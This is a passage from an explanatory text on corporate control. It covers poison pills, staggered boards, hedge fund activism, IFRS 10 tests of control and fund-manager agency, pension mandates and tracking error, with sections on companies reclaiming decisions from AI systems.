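The problem is also smaller when a company has a large shareholder. If Harrow's 7 percent shareholder made the bid herself, she would gain $28 million on the shares she already owned. She could pay everyone else the full $12, cover the $20 million of costs and keep $8 million. If someone else bid $10, she might realise that the bid would fail without her shares, leaving them worth $8. She would then probably sell.

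### Poison pills and staggered boards

Managers can also block a bid that shareholders would accept. The best-known defence is the poison pill, which the lawyer Martin Lipton devised in 1982. If anyone acquires more than a set percentage of the company without the board's approval, the pill gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares cheaply.

Suppose Harrow's pill takes effect at 15 percent, and a bidder buys 15 million shares at $8. The other shareholders may then buy one new share at $4 for each of the 85 million they own. If they all do, Harrow has 185 million shares and the bidder's stake falls to 8.1 percent. The company is worth its original $800 million plus the $340 million it raised, or $6.16 a share. The bidder's $120 million investment is now worth about $92 million. Bidders almost always stay below the threshold to avoid this loss, which is how the pill works.

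A board can cancel its own poison pill, so the bidder's remaining option is to replace the directors with people who will cancel it. A staggered board makes this slow because shareholders elect only a third of the directors each year, so a challenger needs to win at two annual meetings to get a majority. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids, which the target's board opposes, between 1996 and 2000. They found that an effective staggered board raised the target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent.

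Most of the largest American companies have since given up staggered boards. Pills are harder to count because a board can adopt one overnight without asking shareholders. The lawyers Alsheimer, Ho and Shim (2026), in *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint*, advise boards to keep a "shelf rights plan", a pill drafted in advance for use when needed. So a company with no pill today may be as well defended as one that has a pill in place.

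Defences don't always hurt shareholders. In 2010 the industrial gas company Air Products bid for its rival Airgas, which had both a pill and a staggered board. Air Products won three board seats, but its own nominees came to agree with the other directors that its offer of $70 a share was too low. A Delaware judge let Airgas keep the pill, and Air Products gave up. Less than five years later another company agreed to pay $143 a share, an increase much larger than the stock market's over the same period. The directors had been right about the price, but they had prevented shareholders from deciding for themselves.

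### Takeover premiums and the quiet life

Gregor Andrade, Mark Mitchell and Erik Stafford found that bidders in American mergers from 1973 to 1998 typically paid about 38 percent more than the target's market price. A bidder may pay a premium because it expects to replace bad managers, close duplicate offices or raise prices after absorbing a competitor, or because it is too optimistic. A high premium therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the target was badly managed. On average, the combined value of the two companies rose by only about 2 percent when they announced the merger, and the buyer's shares fell slightly. Target boards opposed only about 8 percent of the bids.

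*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the merger evidence, concludes that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all". That goes too far if the main benefit is that the threat of a takeover deters bad management, since this benefit would appear at companies that nobody buys.

In 2003, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how managers behaved after many American states passed laws in the 1980s and early 1990s that made hostile takeovers harder. They compared factories owned by companies under these laws with factories owned by other companies. After the laws passed, the protected companies paid their workers more, especially office staff. They also closed fewer old factories and built fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. Managers who had less reason to fear a takeover seemed to prefer what the researchers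 called the quiet life to expanding their companies.

Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan later questioned whether the laws could have caused this. Companies could already use poison pills, a stronger defense, so the laws may have given managers little extra protection. If they are right, the comparison may reflect other differences between the companies. The earlier study still gives researchers good reason to look at wages and factory closures as well as takeovers, but it does not settle how much the threat of a bid disciplines managers.

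### How an activist campaign works

An activist usually buys a minority stake in a company. Hedge funds, which are private investment funds for wealthy people and institutions, have run most activist campaigns in recent decades. An investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a public company and wants to influence its management must disclose this in a filing called Schedule 13D within five business days, down from ten days in the past. The activist typically talks to the board in private first, then publishes its criticisms and nominates directors if the talks fail. The two sides either settle, often by giving the activist one or two board seats, or compete for shareholders' votes.

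Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008), in *The Returns to Hedge Fund Activism*, studied 1,059 of these interventions by 236 hedge funds at 882 American companies between 2001 and 2006. From 20 trading days before the filing that announced the intervention to 20 days after, the target's shares rose 7 to 8 percent more than the market's movements would predict, and they did not fall back over the following year. The activists achieved their main stated goal in 40.6 percent of cases and part of it in another 25.8 percent.

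This success rate covers all demands, and few of them were for control. In 15 percent of cases the fund wanted more independent directors or better representation for investors, and in 5.6 percent it wanted to remove the chief executive or chairman. Other demands included a larger dividend or the sale of a division. A board that agrees to pay a dividend has shown that investors can influence it, but it remains in control.

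Activists face a free-rider problem too. Burkart and Lee (2015), in *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids*, note that a bidder has to pay the other shareholders for the improvement in advance, while an activist pays the whole cost of a campaign and shares the gains with everyone. The median stake in the 2008 study was about 6 percent of the company and cost $12 million, so a 7 percent rise would be worth $840,000. Nickolay Gantchev estimated in 2013 that a campaign that ended in a proxy fight cost the activist an average of $10.7 million. Funds that go that far presumably have larger stakes, but Gantchev found that costs used up more than two thirds of activists' gains, leaving the average fund with almost nothing.

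Activists increasingly use AI to find targets, according to Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026). This may be making the search cheaper, but winning the votes is still expensive.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In December 2020 a new investment firm called Engine No. 1 began a campaign at ExxonMobil, arguing that the company had spent badly and had no serious plan for a world that used less oil. The firm owned about 0.02 percent of the shares, worth roughly $50 million at the time of the vote, and expected to spend about $30 million on the campaign. To recover that from its own shares, it would have needed ExxonMobil's share price to rise by 60 percent.

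In May 2021 ExxonMobil's shareholders elected three of Engine No. 1's four candidates to the 12-member board. The largest index fund managers had each supported at least some of these candidates. Engine No. 1 held 0.02 percent of the shares, so a power index would correctly have given it practically no power. It supplied the candidates and the argument, but the power belonged to the institutions whose votes it won. Before the campaign, a researcher could reasonably have concluded from the share register that ExxonMobil's managers controlled the company.

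ExxonMobil's managers lost the vote, but they may not have lost control of the company. Their opponents won only three of the 12 board seats, and two years later ExxonMobil agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion.

### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The number of activist campaigns reported varies widely by source. For the first half of 2026, Barclays (2026) counted 136 worldwide, Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) counted 184, and Bloomberg's *H1 2026 Global Activism Review* (2026) counted 390. Compared with a year earlier, Barclays' count rose 5 percent and Lazard's rose 20 percent, while Bloomberg's fell by one campaign.

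Activists won a record 183 board seats at American companies in 2025, 89 percent of them by settlement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Pause, Pivot, Pressure* (2026). Only eight activists won seats through a vote. Settlements have dominated since 2022, when new rules put the company's and the activist's candidates on the same proxy card. Shareholders can now choose individuals from each side, so neither side is likely to win outright.

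In 2026 activists launched more campaigns but succeeded less often. Alsheimer and colleagues counted 84 campaigns by 1 June at companies worth at least $300 million. Activists won board seats in about 17 percent of them, down from 27 percent a year earlier. Settlements accounted for 24 of the 25 seats.

Settlements can have larger effects than one would expect from the number of board seats activists gain. *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (Rossman, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 American chief executives resigned in 2025 within a year of an activist campaign at their company, up from the previous record of 27. Some would have left anyway, since boards were replacing unusually many chief executives that year. But *2025 Shareholder Activism Trends and What to Expect in 2026* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that many settlements quickly led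 to the chief executive's resignation, even when the activist had not asked for it.

A settlement is harder to interpret than a vote. A board might give up two seats because it expects to lose, in which case it has recognised the shareholders' power. But it might also do so to avoid spending months on a fight, and then it may have kept control by conceding little.

### The charge of short-termism

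Critics of activist funds say the funds raise a company's share price by cutting research or borrowing to pay dividends, then sell before the damage appears. In the 2008 study, the median fund that had sold down its stake did so 369 days after its first filing. This figure excludes the nearly half of cases in which the researchers found no record of a sale. The funds' overall trading suggests they held their shares for closer to 20 months.

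In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang followed companies for five years after about 2,000 interventions. They found no evidence that early gains came at the expense of later performance, even when activists had made companies cut investment or had openly fought the board. Share prices also did not tend to fall after the activists left.

Showing that activists caused the improvements is harder, because hedge funds choose their targets and some may be good at finding companies that were about to recover. In *Governance by Persuasion* (2022), Brav, Jiang and Li extended the data to 4,657 interventions from 1994 to 2018. They acknowledge that comparisons with similar companies probably measure both stock-picking and the effects of activism, but still conclude from the wider research that activists improve companies on average. Ed deHaan, David Larcker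 and Charles McClure found in 2019 that the long-term share gains came mainly from the smallest fifth of targets. When they gave larger companies more weight, the average gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The studies answer the charge of short-termism fairly well. They are less convincing as evidence that activists make large companies better.

### Dormant control

Shareholders' control is dormant while they leave the managers alone and becomes visible only in a contest, as Rockefeller's did at Standard Oil of Indiana. Managers' control can also be dormant, since a board with an unused poison pill looks much like one with no defences.

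A long period without a contest for control is only weak evidence about whether shareholders could remove a company's managers. Suppose shareholders could remove the managers at half of all companies, and managers at the other half are secure. Challengers know roughly which companies are which, so they start a contest in 2 percent of years at the first kind and 1 percent at the second. The chance of ten years without a contest is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, at the first kind and 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent, at the second. If we know only that a company has gone ten years without a contest, the probability that its managers are secure rises from 50 to only 53 percent.

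Some evidence suggests that the threat of intervention affects managers even at companies no one has targeted. Brav, Jiang and Li report that when activists target a company, similar companies in its market also change their policies and improve, though by less. Their managers seem to expect that they could be next. Losing an advisory vote on executive pay may also be a warning sign. *Pause, Pivot, Pressure* reports that a quarter of the Russell 3000 companies that lost such a vote in 2024 attracted an activist in 2025. It is hard to know how strong a warning this is without the rate for other companies.

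Contests are better evidence, but activists tend to choose companies whose shareholders they expect to support them, so their success rate probably exaggerates shareholders' power at other companies. If managers lose, somebody could remove them, but a win is harder to interpret. The managers may be entrenched, or the shareholders may have listened to both sides and preferred them.

### Taking decisions back from an AI system

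Activists have begun to challenge companies' decisions about AI. Lazard found that 46 percent of campaigns at technology companies in the first half of 2026 made demands about strategy, many of them about AI. *Wildest Campaigns of 2026* (Giblin, 2026) reports that activists pressed well-known technology companies to integrate AI and cut costs. A successful campaign may therefore lead a company to delegate more to AI.

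A takeover can replace the people who chose an AI system but leave the system in place. Suppose a bidder buys Harrow, dismisses the board and keeps the AI system that sets prices and orders steel. She might keep it because it works well, because nobody at Harrow remembers how to do the job, or because the only two alternatives depend on the same AI provider. Harrow's daily decisions might then stay the same under its new owner and directors.

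For a more direct test, Harrow's directors could choose an ordinary week, withdraw the system's authority to place orders, and have employees take over those decisions. They would record how long the handover took, how many decisions employees made on time, and what the week cost compared with similar weeks. They should also check whether the system's earlier orders still went through, because in Robinhood's employee test such orders could go through even after a tester switched an automation off.

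Repeating the exercise would show whether Harrow is losing its ability to do without the system. Suppose the system handles 2,000 purchase orders a week, and employees working without it can process 1,800 of them in the first year but only 900 in the third. Harrow would then be more dependent on the system, even if its results were excellent throughout.

A planned exercise is easier than a real contest because everybody knows the AI system will soon be back. The provider has no reason to resist, and employees can postpone difficult decisions. Some exercises should come without warning, last too long for employees to wait them out, and exclude the provider's help. The directors could also test switching to another provider, which doesn't require employees who can do the system's work themselves.

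The exercise would give the directors an estimate of what it would cost to hire and train people to take the decisions back. Poor results would not prove that Harrow had lost control, because it could still hire and train those people. But if doing so would cost $2 million, the provider could raise its prices or let the service deteriorate by almost that much before it was worth the directors' while to act.

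## What do accounting rules count as control?

When Means could not tell who controlled a company, he could make a careful guess. Accountants need a firmer answer, because a company that controls another must add all of the other's assets and debts to its own accounts. Accountants call this consolidation. They call the controlling company the parent and the other the subsidiary.

Suppose Harrow Tools owns 45 percent of a finance company with $500 million of assets and $400 million of debts. If Harrow controls the finance company, Harrow's balance sheet will include all of its assets and debts, with a separate line for the other owners' share of the $100 million difference. If Harrow doesn't control it, the balance sheet will probably show only an investment of about $45 million. The $400 million of debt will be missing, so a company that wants to look less indebted has a reason to deny that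 it has control.

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that listed companies follow in much of the world outside the United States. Its *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), known as IFRS 10, defines control.

### Two tests that disagreed

IFRS 10 replaced two older tests of control in 2013. Under IAS 27, control meant the power to govern a company's financial and operating policies so as to benefit from its activities. SIC-12 covered special purpose entities, which are set up for one narrow task, such as holding a pool of loans. SIC-12 put more weight on who bore the risks and received the rewards.

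Accountants often disagreed about which test applied. The IASB's *Effect analysis* (2011) gives the example of a manager that owns 45 percent of a fund and chooses its investments. Accountants who used IAS 27 concluded that the manager controlled the fund, because it made the decisions. Those who used SIC-12 concluded that it didn't, because it bore less than half of the risk.

Companies could also design their arrangements around the tests. In another of the IASB's cases, an investor has 40 percent of the votes and an option to buy another 20 percent for a nominal price. The investor can exercise the option in any week of the year except the last, when the accounts are due. IAS 27 counted only options that the holder could exercise at the time, so some accountants ignored this one.

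The financial crisis that began in 2007 made it more urgent to fix these weaknesses, because investors could not see the risks that companies faced from off-balance-sheet vehicles. G20 leaders and others asked for a review, according to the IASB's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011).

### Power, returns and the link between them

Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a company only if it meets three conditions:

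- it has power over the company, meaning rights that currently enable it to direct the relevant activities, which are those that significantly affect the company's returns;
- its own returns from the company can vary with the company's performance;
- it can use its power to affect those returns.

At Harrow the relevant activities would include buying steel, selling tools, raising money and appointing senior managers. Sometimes two investors direct different activities. One might develop a medicine and get it approved, while the other makes and sells it. Accountants must then decide which activities affect the returns most, because only one investor can have control. The IASB didn't prescribe a method for deciding. It also didn't require an investor to direct every relevant activity to have power, because it feared that such a rule would let companies avoid consolidation by giving a few decisions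 to somebody else.

Like Means, the IASB distinguishes having power from using it. An investor with 70 percent of the votes normally has power even if it never votes, and a rival with 30 percent doesn't gain power by voting at every meeting. Evidence that an investor has been directing a company's activities can help to show that it has power, but isn't conclusive.

The rights must be substantive, meaning that the holder can use them in practice. A heavy financial penalty, a lack of information or the absence of another manager able to do the job could prevent this. Protective rights, such as a lender's right to seize assets after a missed payment, don't give power. But if a borrower breaks the terms of a loan and the lender can then use its rights, accountants must reassess control. The IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about the standards, confirmed this in 2013. A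 bank that takes charge of an indebted company can therefore count as controlling it under the rules, a case Means had treated as an exception to his own test.

The IASB defines returns broadly, including dividends, fees, cost savings and access to proprietary knowledge, so many private benefits of control would count. Even fixed interest on a bond is a variable return, because the borrower may fail to pay it. An investor with no variable returns cannot have control, since it has no way to benefit from its power.

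Under these rules, the Pennsylvania Railroad would have had no parent, because its largest shareholder held 0.34 percent of its stock. That result is right for a balance sheet, but it leaves out the fact that the railroad's managers chose their own successors.

### Control with less than half the votes

IFRS 10 has no fixed ownership threshold. Accountants look at how large the biggest holding is, how the other shares are divided and what else the holder can do. The IASB illustrates this with several companies:

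| Largest holding | Other holdings | Other facts | Does the largest holder have power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Thousands, none above 1% | No arrangements to vote together | Yes |
| 45% | Two of 26%, three of 1% | None | No |
| 45% | Eleven of 5% | None | Unclear without more evidence |
| 40% | Twelve of 5% | An agreement lets it appoint and remove the managers | Yes |
| 35% | Three of 5%, the rest 1% or less | Holders of 75% of the votes took part in recent meetings | No |

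In the last case, the other shareholders who turn up together have 40 percent of the votes, enough to defeat the largest holder if they agree. The largest holder might have won every vote so far, but only because enough of them sided with it.

The two companies with a 45 percent holder show how this approach differs from a power index. The Banzhaf swing probability, which is the chance that a holder decides a vote if all votes are independent, is 0.5 for the holder that faces two large rivals and 0.99 for the one that faces eleven small ones. The second figure is so high because ten of the eleven would have to oppose the holder to block a motion it supports. The IASB is reasonably more cautious, since eleven investors can meet and agree on how to vote.

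When shareholdings alone don't show whether an investor has control, accountants look for signs of practical power. For example, the investor might dominate the nomination of directors or the collection of proxies, or get its choice of managers appointed without a contractual right. If the answer is still unclear, accountants treat the investor as not having control. Berle and Means, by contrast, presumed that management had control in many doubtful cases.

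The IASB did not intend to require investors to consolidate companies in which they held only 10 or 15 percent. If a company had owned Rockefeller's 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana, its case for consolidation would have been weak before the proxy fight and stronger afterwards.

A contract can give one company control of another without a majority of the votes. In one case from the *Effect analysis*, a cheese maker sells 70 percent of a subsidiary to the public and signs a contract to run all of the subsidiary's activities. Cancelling the contract takes 75 percent of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot cancel it even if they all agree, and the cheese maker keeps control with its remaining 30 percent.

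### Principal or agent?

A fund manager usually has power over the fund, because it chooses the investments, and its fee is a variable return. Under the third condition, however, it controls the fund only if it is a principal, meaning that it uses its power primarily for its own benefit. A manager that acts primarily for the benefit of others is an agent. Without this condition, large management firms would have to add trillions of dollars of other people's money to their balance sheets.

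The IASB based this distinction on Jensen and Meckling's definition of agency. It decided that a legal duty to serve investors was not enough to make a manager an agent, because almost every manager could claim to have one. A manager that owned 95 percent of its fund would mostly be serving itself, whatever its contract required.

Accountants must instead consider four factors, which paragraphs B58 to B72 of the standard set out:

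- Scope of authority covers what the contract and the law allow the manager to do, and how much discretion it has. A manager that helped to design the fund may have used the opportunity to secure power for itself. Limits on its discretion do not automatically make it an agent, because few parents have unlimited power over their subsidiaries either.
- Other parties' rights include removal rights, which take away the manager's authority, and rights to approve its decisions. A manager that needs a few other parties' approval before it acts is generally an agent.
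- Pay must be in proportion to the work, on terms that are customary for similar services. A manager whose pay fails this condition cannot be an agent, but passing does not prove that it is one. The larger and more variable the pay is compared with the fund's returns, the more likely the manager is a principal.
- Exposure through other interests includes the manager's own investment in the fund and any guarantees it has given. It matters more if the manager would take losses before the other investors.

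The weight of each factor depends on the case, with one exception. If a single party can remove the manager without cause and has the practical ability to do so, the manager is an agent, and accountants need not weigh the other factors. That party can dismiss the manager because it dislikes one trade, without proving misconduct or persuading anyone else, so the manager can keep making decisions only as long as that party allows it.

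The same removal right is much weaker if 10,000 investors share it and need a majority to use it, because they would be as hard to organise as the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders. The IASB therefore gives removal rights less weight when more people must agree to use them.

If investors can dismiss the manager only for breach of contract, their right is merely protective, because they can do nothing about decisions they think are poor as long as the manager keeps to the contract.

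A weakness of the rule about a single party is that it makes the manager an agent even if the party with the removal right hasn't looked at the fund for ten years. This follows from treating power as something an investor can have without using it, but it means the classification shows little about who is paying attention.

### Fund managers with 2, 20 and 35 percent

The IASB applies the four factors to a series of imaginary fund managers, all of whom receive market rates for their work.

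| Manager's investment | Pay | Other investors' right to remove the manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the fund | 1% of assets a year | None | Agent |
| 2% of the fund | 1% of assets, plus 20% of all profits if they reach a set level | Majority vote, only for breach of contract | Agent |
| 20% of the fund | Same | Same | May be a principal |
| 20% of the fund | Same | An independent board reappoints the manager each year | Agent |
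| 35% of the equity, which takes the first losses | 1% of assets, plus 10% of profits if they exceed a set level | Majority vote of many scattered investors, without cause | Principal |

The manager with 10 percent must work within the narrow limits of the fund's mandate, which helps make it an agent even though the investors cannot dismiss it. The investors can withdraw their money, with some restrictions.

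The next two managers have wide discretion and differ only in the size of their investment. Suppose the fund holds $1 billion and makes a profit of $100 million, enough to trigger the performance fee. Leaving aside the 1 percent fee, a manager with 2 percent of the fund would receive $20 million for performance and $1.6 million on its own investment. A manager with 20 percent would receive the same $20 million for performance, plus $16 million on its investment. If the fund lost $100 million, the first manager would lose $2 million and the second $20 million. The larger investment gives the manager much more reason to run the fund for itself, and the other investors can't remove it for doing so.

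The IASB mentioned 20 percent as a level that a manager might consider sufficient for control but did not make this a rule. A fixed level would have given managers a reason to keep their stakes just below it.

If there is an independent board, the manager with 20 percent can count as an agent again. In this example, the other investors appoint the directors, the board decides each year whether to keep the manager, and other firms could do the work. The IASB does not count the board as a single party, because it regards the board as a way for the investors to exercise their own rights. The board's power to replace the manager is therefore not conclusive by itself, but here it outweighs the manager's investment.

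The last manager holds 35 percent of the vehicle's equity, which takes the first losses. Equity makes up only a tenth of the vehicle's funding and debt the rest, so the manager's stake is 3.5 percent of all the money. If $1 billion of assets lost $50 million, the manager would lose $17.5 million, half of its $35 million investment. An ordinary 3.5 percent share of the fund would lose $1.75 million. Accountants give the manager's exposure more weight than the removal rights, because so many scattered investors would have to act together to use those rights.

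Here a small stake helps to show that a manager is only an agent, whereas in the research on wedges a controller with a small stake has the most reason to waste other people's money. The two are compatible because the IASB was deciding whose accounts should include the fund, not predicting who would behave badly. An agent with no stake may still serve its investors poorly.

A decision-maker can be an agent even when nobody else is in control. In one case from the *Effect analysis*, a corporation owns 55 percent of a fund but can't change its strategy or remove the manager without cause. The manager owns none of the fund and receives a market fee of 2 percent. The corporation lacks power and the manager is an agent, so nobody consolidates the fund.

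If a fund has only one outside investor and its manager is an agent, the manager can only be acting for that investor, but the investor still has to assess whether it controls the fund. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *IFRIC Update March 2026* (2026) reports that the committee discussed how to make this assessment and left the question for a later meeting.

### Vehicles that run on preset rules

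Some vehicles need almost no decisions after they start. A company might sell its customers' unpaid bills to a vehicle, which pays for them with money raised from investors. Another firm collects the customers' payments and passes them on according to rules in the founding documents. Accountants described such vehicles as being on "autopilot".

Under SIC-12, a vehicle's preset rules were often evidence of control, because whoever wrote them was assumed to have already made all the important decisions for its own benefit. Some commenters on the draft of IFRS 10 wanted to keep this approach. The IASB disagreed because several parties usually negotiate a vehicle's design, and one of them may have nothing more to do with it once it is running. Under IFRS 10, helping to design a vehicle may show that an investor had a chance to obtain power, but that alone is not enough for control.

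Accountants now look for the decisions that a vehicle's rules leave open. In one of the IASB's cases, a company sells its customers' bills to a vehicle but still decides what to do when a customer doesn't pay. It also holds the tenth of the vehicle's debt that absorbs losses first. Handling unpaid bills is the only activity that can significantly affect the vehicle's returns, so the seller has power over it even if every customer has paid so far. The seller must consolidate the vehicle whether or not it bears most of the risk.

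If a vehicle's rules left nothing to decide, it might have no parent. The IASB considered using exposure to risk as a substitute for power in such cases but decided against it.

### Do accountants reach the same answer?

The IASB's approach requires more judgement than a fixed threshold, so it is harder to evade but also harder to apply consistently. The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 10, IFRS 11 and IFRS 12* (2022) concluded that the rules were working as intended. Most respondents agreed that investors could use them to assess control and to tell principals from agents. Some asked for more guidance, and others described cases where the same information could support several conclusions. The IASB took no further action on assessing control.

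This is fairly good evidence that accountants can use the rules, but weaker evidence that two accountants would agree. Of the 84 letters the IASB received, 28 came from companies that prepare accounts or from their industry bodies, and only four from people who use accounts to make decisions. Academic research was mixed on whether IFRS 10 had changed companies' conclusions about control. A stronger test would be to give several accounting firms the same difficult cases and compare their answers.

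American rules use one model for companies that investors control through votes and another for "variable interest entities". The US standard-setter kept both models when the IASB adopted a single one in 2011.

### When an AI system manages the fund

No standard-setter appears to have addressed how these tests apply when an AI system makes the decisions. The IFRS Foundation (2026), which oversees the IASB, lists the use of generative AI among the subjects the board will need research on over the next five years, without mentioning control. The IAASB writes international auditing standards, and its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) is about the use of AI in audits. Applying IFRS 10 to AI systems is therefore an inference from rules the IASB wrote for people and companies.

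IFRS 10 defines a decision maker as an entity with decision-making rights. Software is not an entity in this sense, so it cannot be a principal or an agent, and accountants must assign its decisions to whoever has the right to make them. If Harrow uses an AI system to order steel, those decisions are Harrow's, just as a management firm is the decision maker when it uses one to choose a fund's investments. Replacing employees with software does not change the accounts in either case.

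The AI provider becomes the decision maker only if it has decision-making rights of its own. Imagine a $100 million fund that hires a provider to choose its investments through an AI system. The fund has 500 investors, none with a large share. They can remove the provider only for breach of contract, so their removal rights are merely protective. The provider has wide discretion, which suggests that it is a principal. It has no money in the fund, and therefore no exposure through other interests, which leaves its pay as the remaining factor.

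A provider with a flat market fee of $500,000 a year is almost certainly an agent. The fee equals only 5 percent of a $10 million gain in the fund, and the provider would receive the same amount after a $10 million loss. The fee still counts as a variable return, because the fund might be unable to pay it, but the variation is slight.

If the provider instead receives 20 percent of the profits, it earns $2 million when the fund gains $10 million and nothing when the fund loses money. It is probably still an agent, because the IASB treated a manager as an agent when it received the same share of profits, also charged a fee and held 2 percent of the fund. But if the provider took 60 percent of the profits when similar managers took 20 percent, its pay would no longer be customary, so it could not be an agent. It would presumably have to add the whole $100 million fund to its balance sheet.

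The provider may receive returns beyond its fee. Besides any referral payments, it might use the fund's trading records to improve its models. The IASB lists access to proprietary knowledge as a return, so an accountant who looked only at the provider's invoices could underestimate its returns.

If Harrow were the fund's only outside investor and could end the provider's contract at any time without giving a reason, the provider would be an agent under either fee, as long as Harrow's right was substantive. A brokerage account owner who can disconnect her AI system with one tap is in a similar position to Harrow, although she doesn't have to prepare consolidated accounts.

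Harrow's practical ability to use its right depends partly on what the fund owns. If the fund holds shares in large listed companies, Harrow could hire almost any other manager or sell everything. If it holds thousands of private loans that only the provider's system can value, Harrow may lack both the information and the replacement manager it would need. A trial week without the system would give Harrow's auditors useful evidence.

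The IASB treats a company's reliance on another company's critical technology as a possible sign that the other company has power over it, but only in combination with other rights. So a provider whose system orders all of Harrow's steel would not have to consolidate Harrow for that reason alone, even if Harrow could not operate without the system.

The approach to preset vehicles is useful if a fund's AI system normally runs without instructions. Accountants would look for the decisions that people can still make, such as changing the fund's objectives, stopping the system or replacing its model. Replacing the model could be a relevant activity if the new one would choose very different investments. The contract should show whether the provider needs the fund's consent to replace it.

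Companies must reassess control when the facts change. In March 2026 the IFRS Interpretations Committee considered an amendment to a company's governing document and found that accountants already agreed it called for a new assessment. Growing dependence on an AI system is easier to miss. If Harrow's investment staff leave one by one over five years, nobody amends a document, and its accountants may continue to rely on Harrow's right to dismiss the provider even though Harrow can no longer exercise that right.

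## How tightly do investment mandates bind a portfolio manager?

When accountants decide whether a fund manager is an agent, they consider the scope of its authority. Most of that scope is set by the mandate, a written agreement on what the manager should aim for and what it may not do. Pension trustees who cannot judge whether a bond is a good purchase can still forbid the manager to buy bonds, or to buy too many from one company. But a manager can obey every limit and still do badly, and some limits are so wide that they hardly affect what the manager buys.

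### The terms of a mandate

Suppose Harrow Tools has a $1 billion pension fund, and its trustees hire a firm to invest the money. Their mandate might contain these terms:

| Term | Harrow's version | What the manager still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Beat the benchmark by 1 percentage point a year over three years | How to do it |
| Benchmark | 60 percent in a share index, 40 percent in a bond index | How far to depart from it |
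| Permitted assets | Listed shares and bonds, with no borrowing | Which ones to buy |
| Concentration | No more than 5 percent of the fund in one company | How many companies to hold |
| Risk | Tracking error of no more than 6 percent a year | Where to take the risk |
| Reporting | Holdings and results every quarter | What to trade between reports |
| Breach | Tell the trustees within five days and correct it within thirty | How to correct it |
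| Termination | The trustees may end the contract at a month's notice, without a reason | Nothing |

The termination clause matters most for control, because trustees who can replace the manager can enforce the rest of the mandate. Trustees differ in how quickly they use this power. PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001) reports that San Francisco's public pension fund put managers on a watch list after two quarters of poor results, while Maryland gave them three years and then dismissed them.

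### Calculating tracking error

The trustees judge the manager against a portfolio called the benchmark. Tracking error measures how much the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's varies. *Feasible portfolios under tracking error, β, α and utility constraints* (Daly, Maxwell and van Vuuren, 2018) defines it as the annualised standard deviation of that gap. A manager can calculate it from past returns or forecast it from the fund's current holdings.

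Suppose Harrow's manager moves 10 percent of the fund from bonds to shares, so the fund now has 70 percent in shares and 30 percent in bonds. If shares return *s* and bonds return *b*, the fund's return differs from the benchmark's by

(0.70*s* + 0.30*b*) − (0.60*s* + 0.40*b*) = 0.10(*s* − *b*).

If the gap between share and bond returns has a standard deviation of 15 percent a year, moving 10 percent of the portfolio between shares and bonds, in either direction, gives a tracking error of 0.10 × 15 percent, or 1.5 percent.

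A 6 percent limit is therefore much looser than it sounds. The manager could sell all of Harrow's bonds, which make up 40 percent of the fund, and have a tracking error of exactly 6 percent. It could also cut shares from 60 to 20 percent of the fund.

Tracking error can also miss poor performance. A fund that trails its benchmark by exactly 2 percentage points every year has a tracking error of zero, because the difference never varies.

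A manager can break the limit without trading. If it has moved 30 percent of the fund into shares, its tracking error is 4.5 percent in ordinary times. If markets become turbulent and the standard deviation of the gap rises from 15 to 25 percent, the tracking error of the same holdings rises to 7.5 percent. The manager must then trade during the turmoil or ask the trustees for an exception. Alankar, Maymin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, simulated American portfolios from 2004 to 2026 and found that the cost of such constraints rises sharply in crises. Over the whole period, though, portfolios with tight and loose limits earned about the same return relative to their risk.

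### How the limit can add risk

A manager whose only goals are to beat the benchmark and stay within a tracking error limit has no reason to care about the fund's total risk. Richard Roll worked out the consequences in 1992.

Suppose shares have a volatility (the standard deviation of their yearly returns) of 15 percent, bonds have a volatility of 5 percent, and the correlation between them is about 0.17. The difference between their returns then has a volatility of 15 percent, the figure used above. Harrow's benchmark has a volatility of 9.5 percent. The fund's volatility is 10.9 percent with 70 percent in shares and 8.3 percent with 50 percent in shares. The tracking error is 1.5 percent in both cases, but shares usually have the higher expected return, so the manager will choose the riskier 70 percent allocation.

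The general formula shows where the extra risk comes from:

fund variance = benchmark variance + 2 × covariance + tracking error².

Variance is volatility squared, and the covariance is between the benchmark's return and the fund's return minus the benchmark's. For the fund with 70 percent in shares, the three terms are 91, 24.5 and 2.25. The mandate limits only the last. Most of the added risk comes from the middle term, because the manager has bought more shares, which already made the benchmark risky.

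Roll also found that the manager's best departures from the benchmark do not depend on what is in the benchmark. Given the same forecasts, a manager would add the same positions to a cautious benchmark as to a risky one. Some other portfolio would nearly always have a higher expected return and lower volatility than the resulting fund, but it would have a larger tracking error.

In *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, Jorion (2003) proposed limiting total volatility as well as tracking error. If the fund has to be exactly as volatile as its benchmark, its return relative to the benchmark must be negatively correlated with the benchmark's return, so the manager has to offset any extra risk, for example by buying more shares in emerging markets and holding some cash. The volatility limit reduces expected return only slightly, according to Daly and colleagues, and helps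 most when the tracking error limit is low and the benchmark is itself a poor portfolio.

Adding more constraints eventually stops helping. Daly and colleagues found that a manager could not satisfy more than two such constraints at once. Their example had only three assets and required some measures to take exact values, so it probably overstates the problem for a large fund whose mandate sets only maximums.

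### Why owners restrict managers at all

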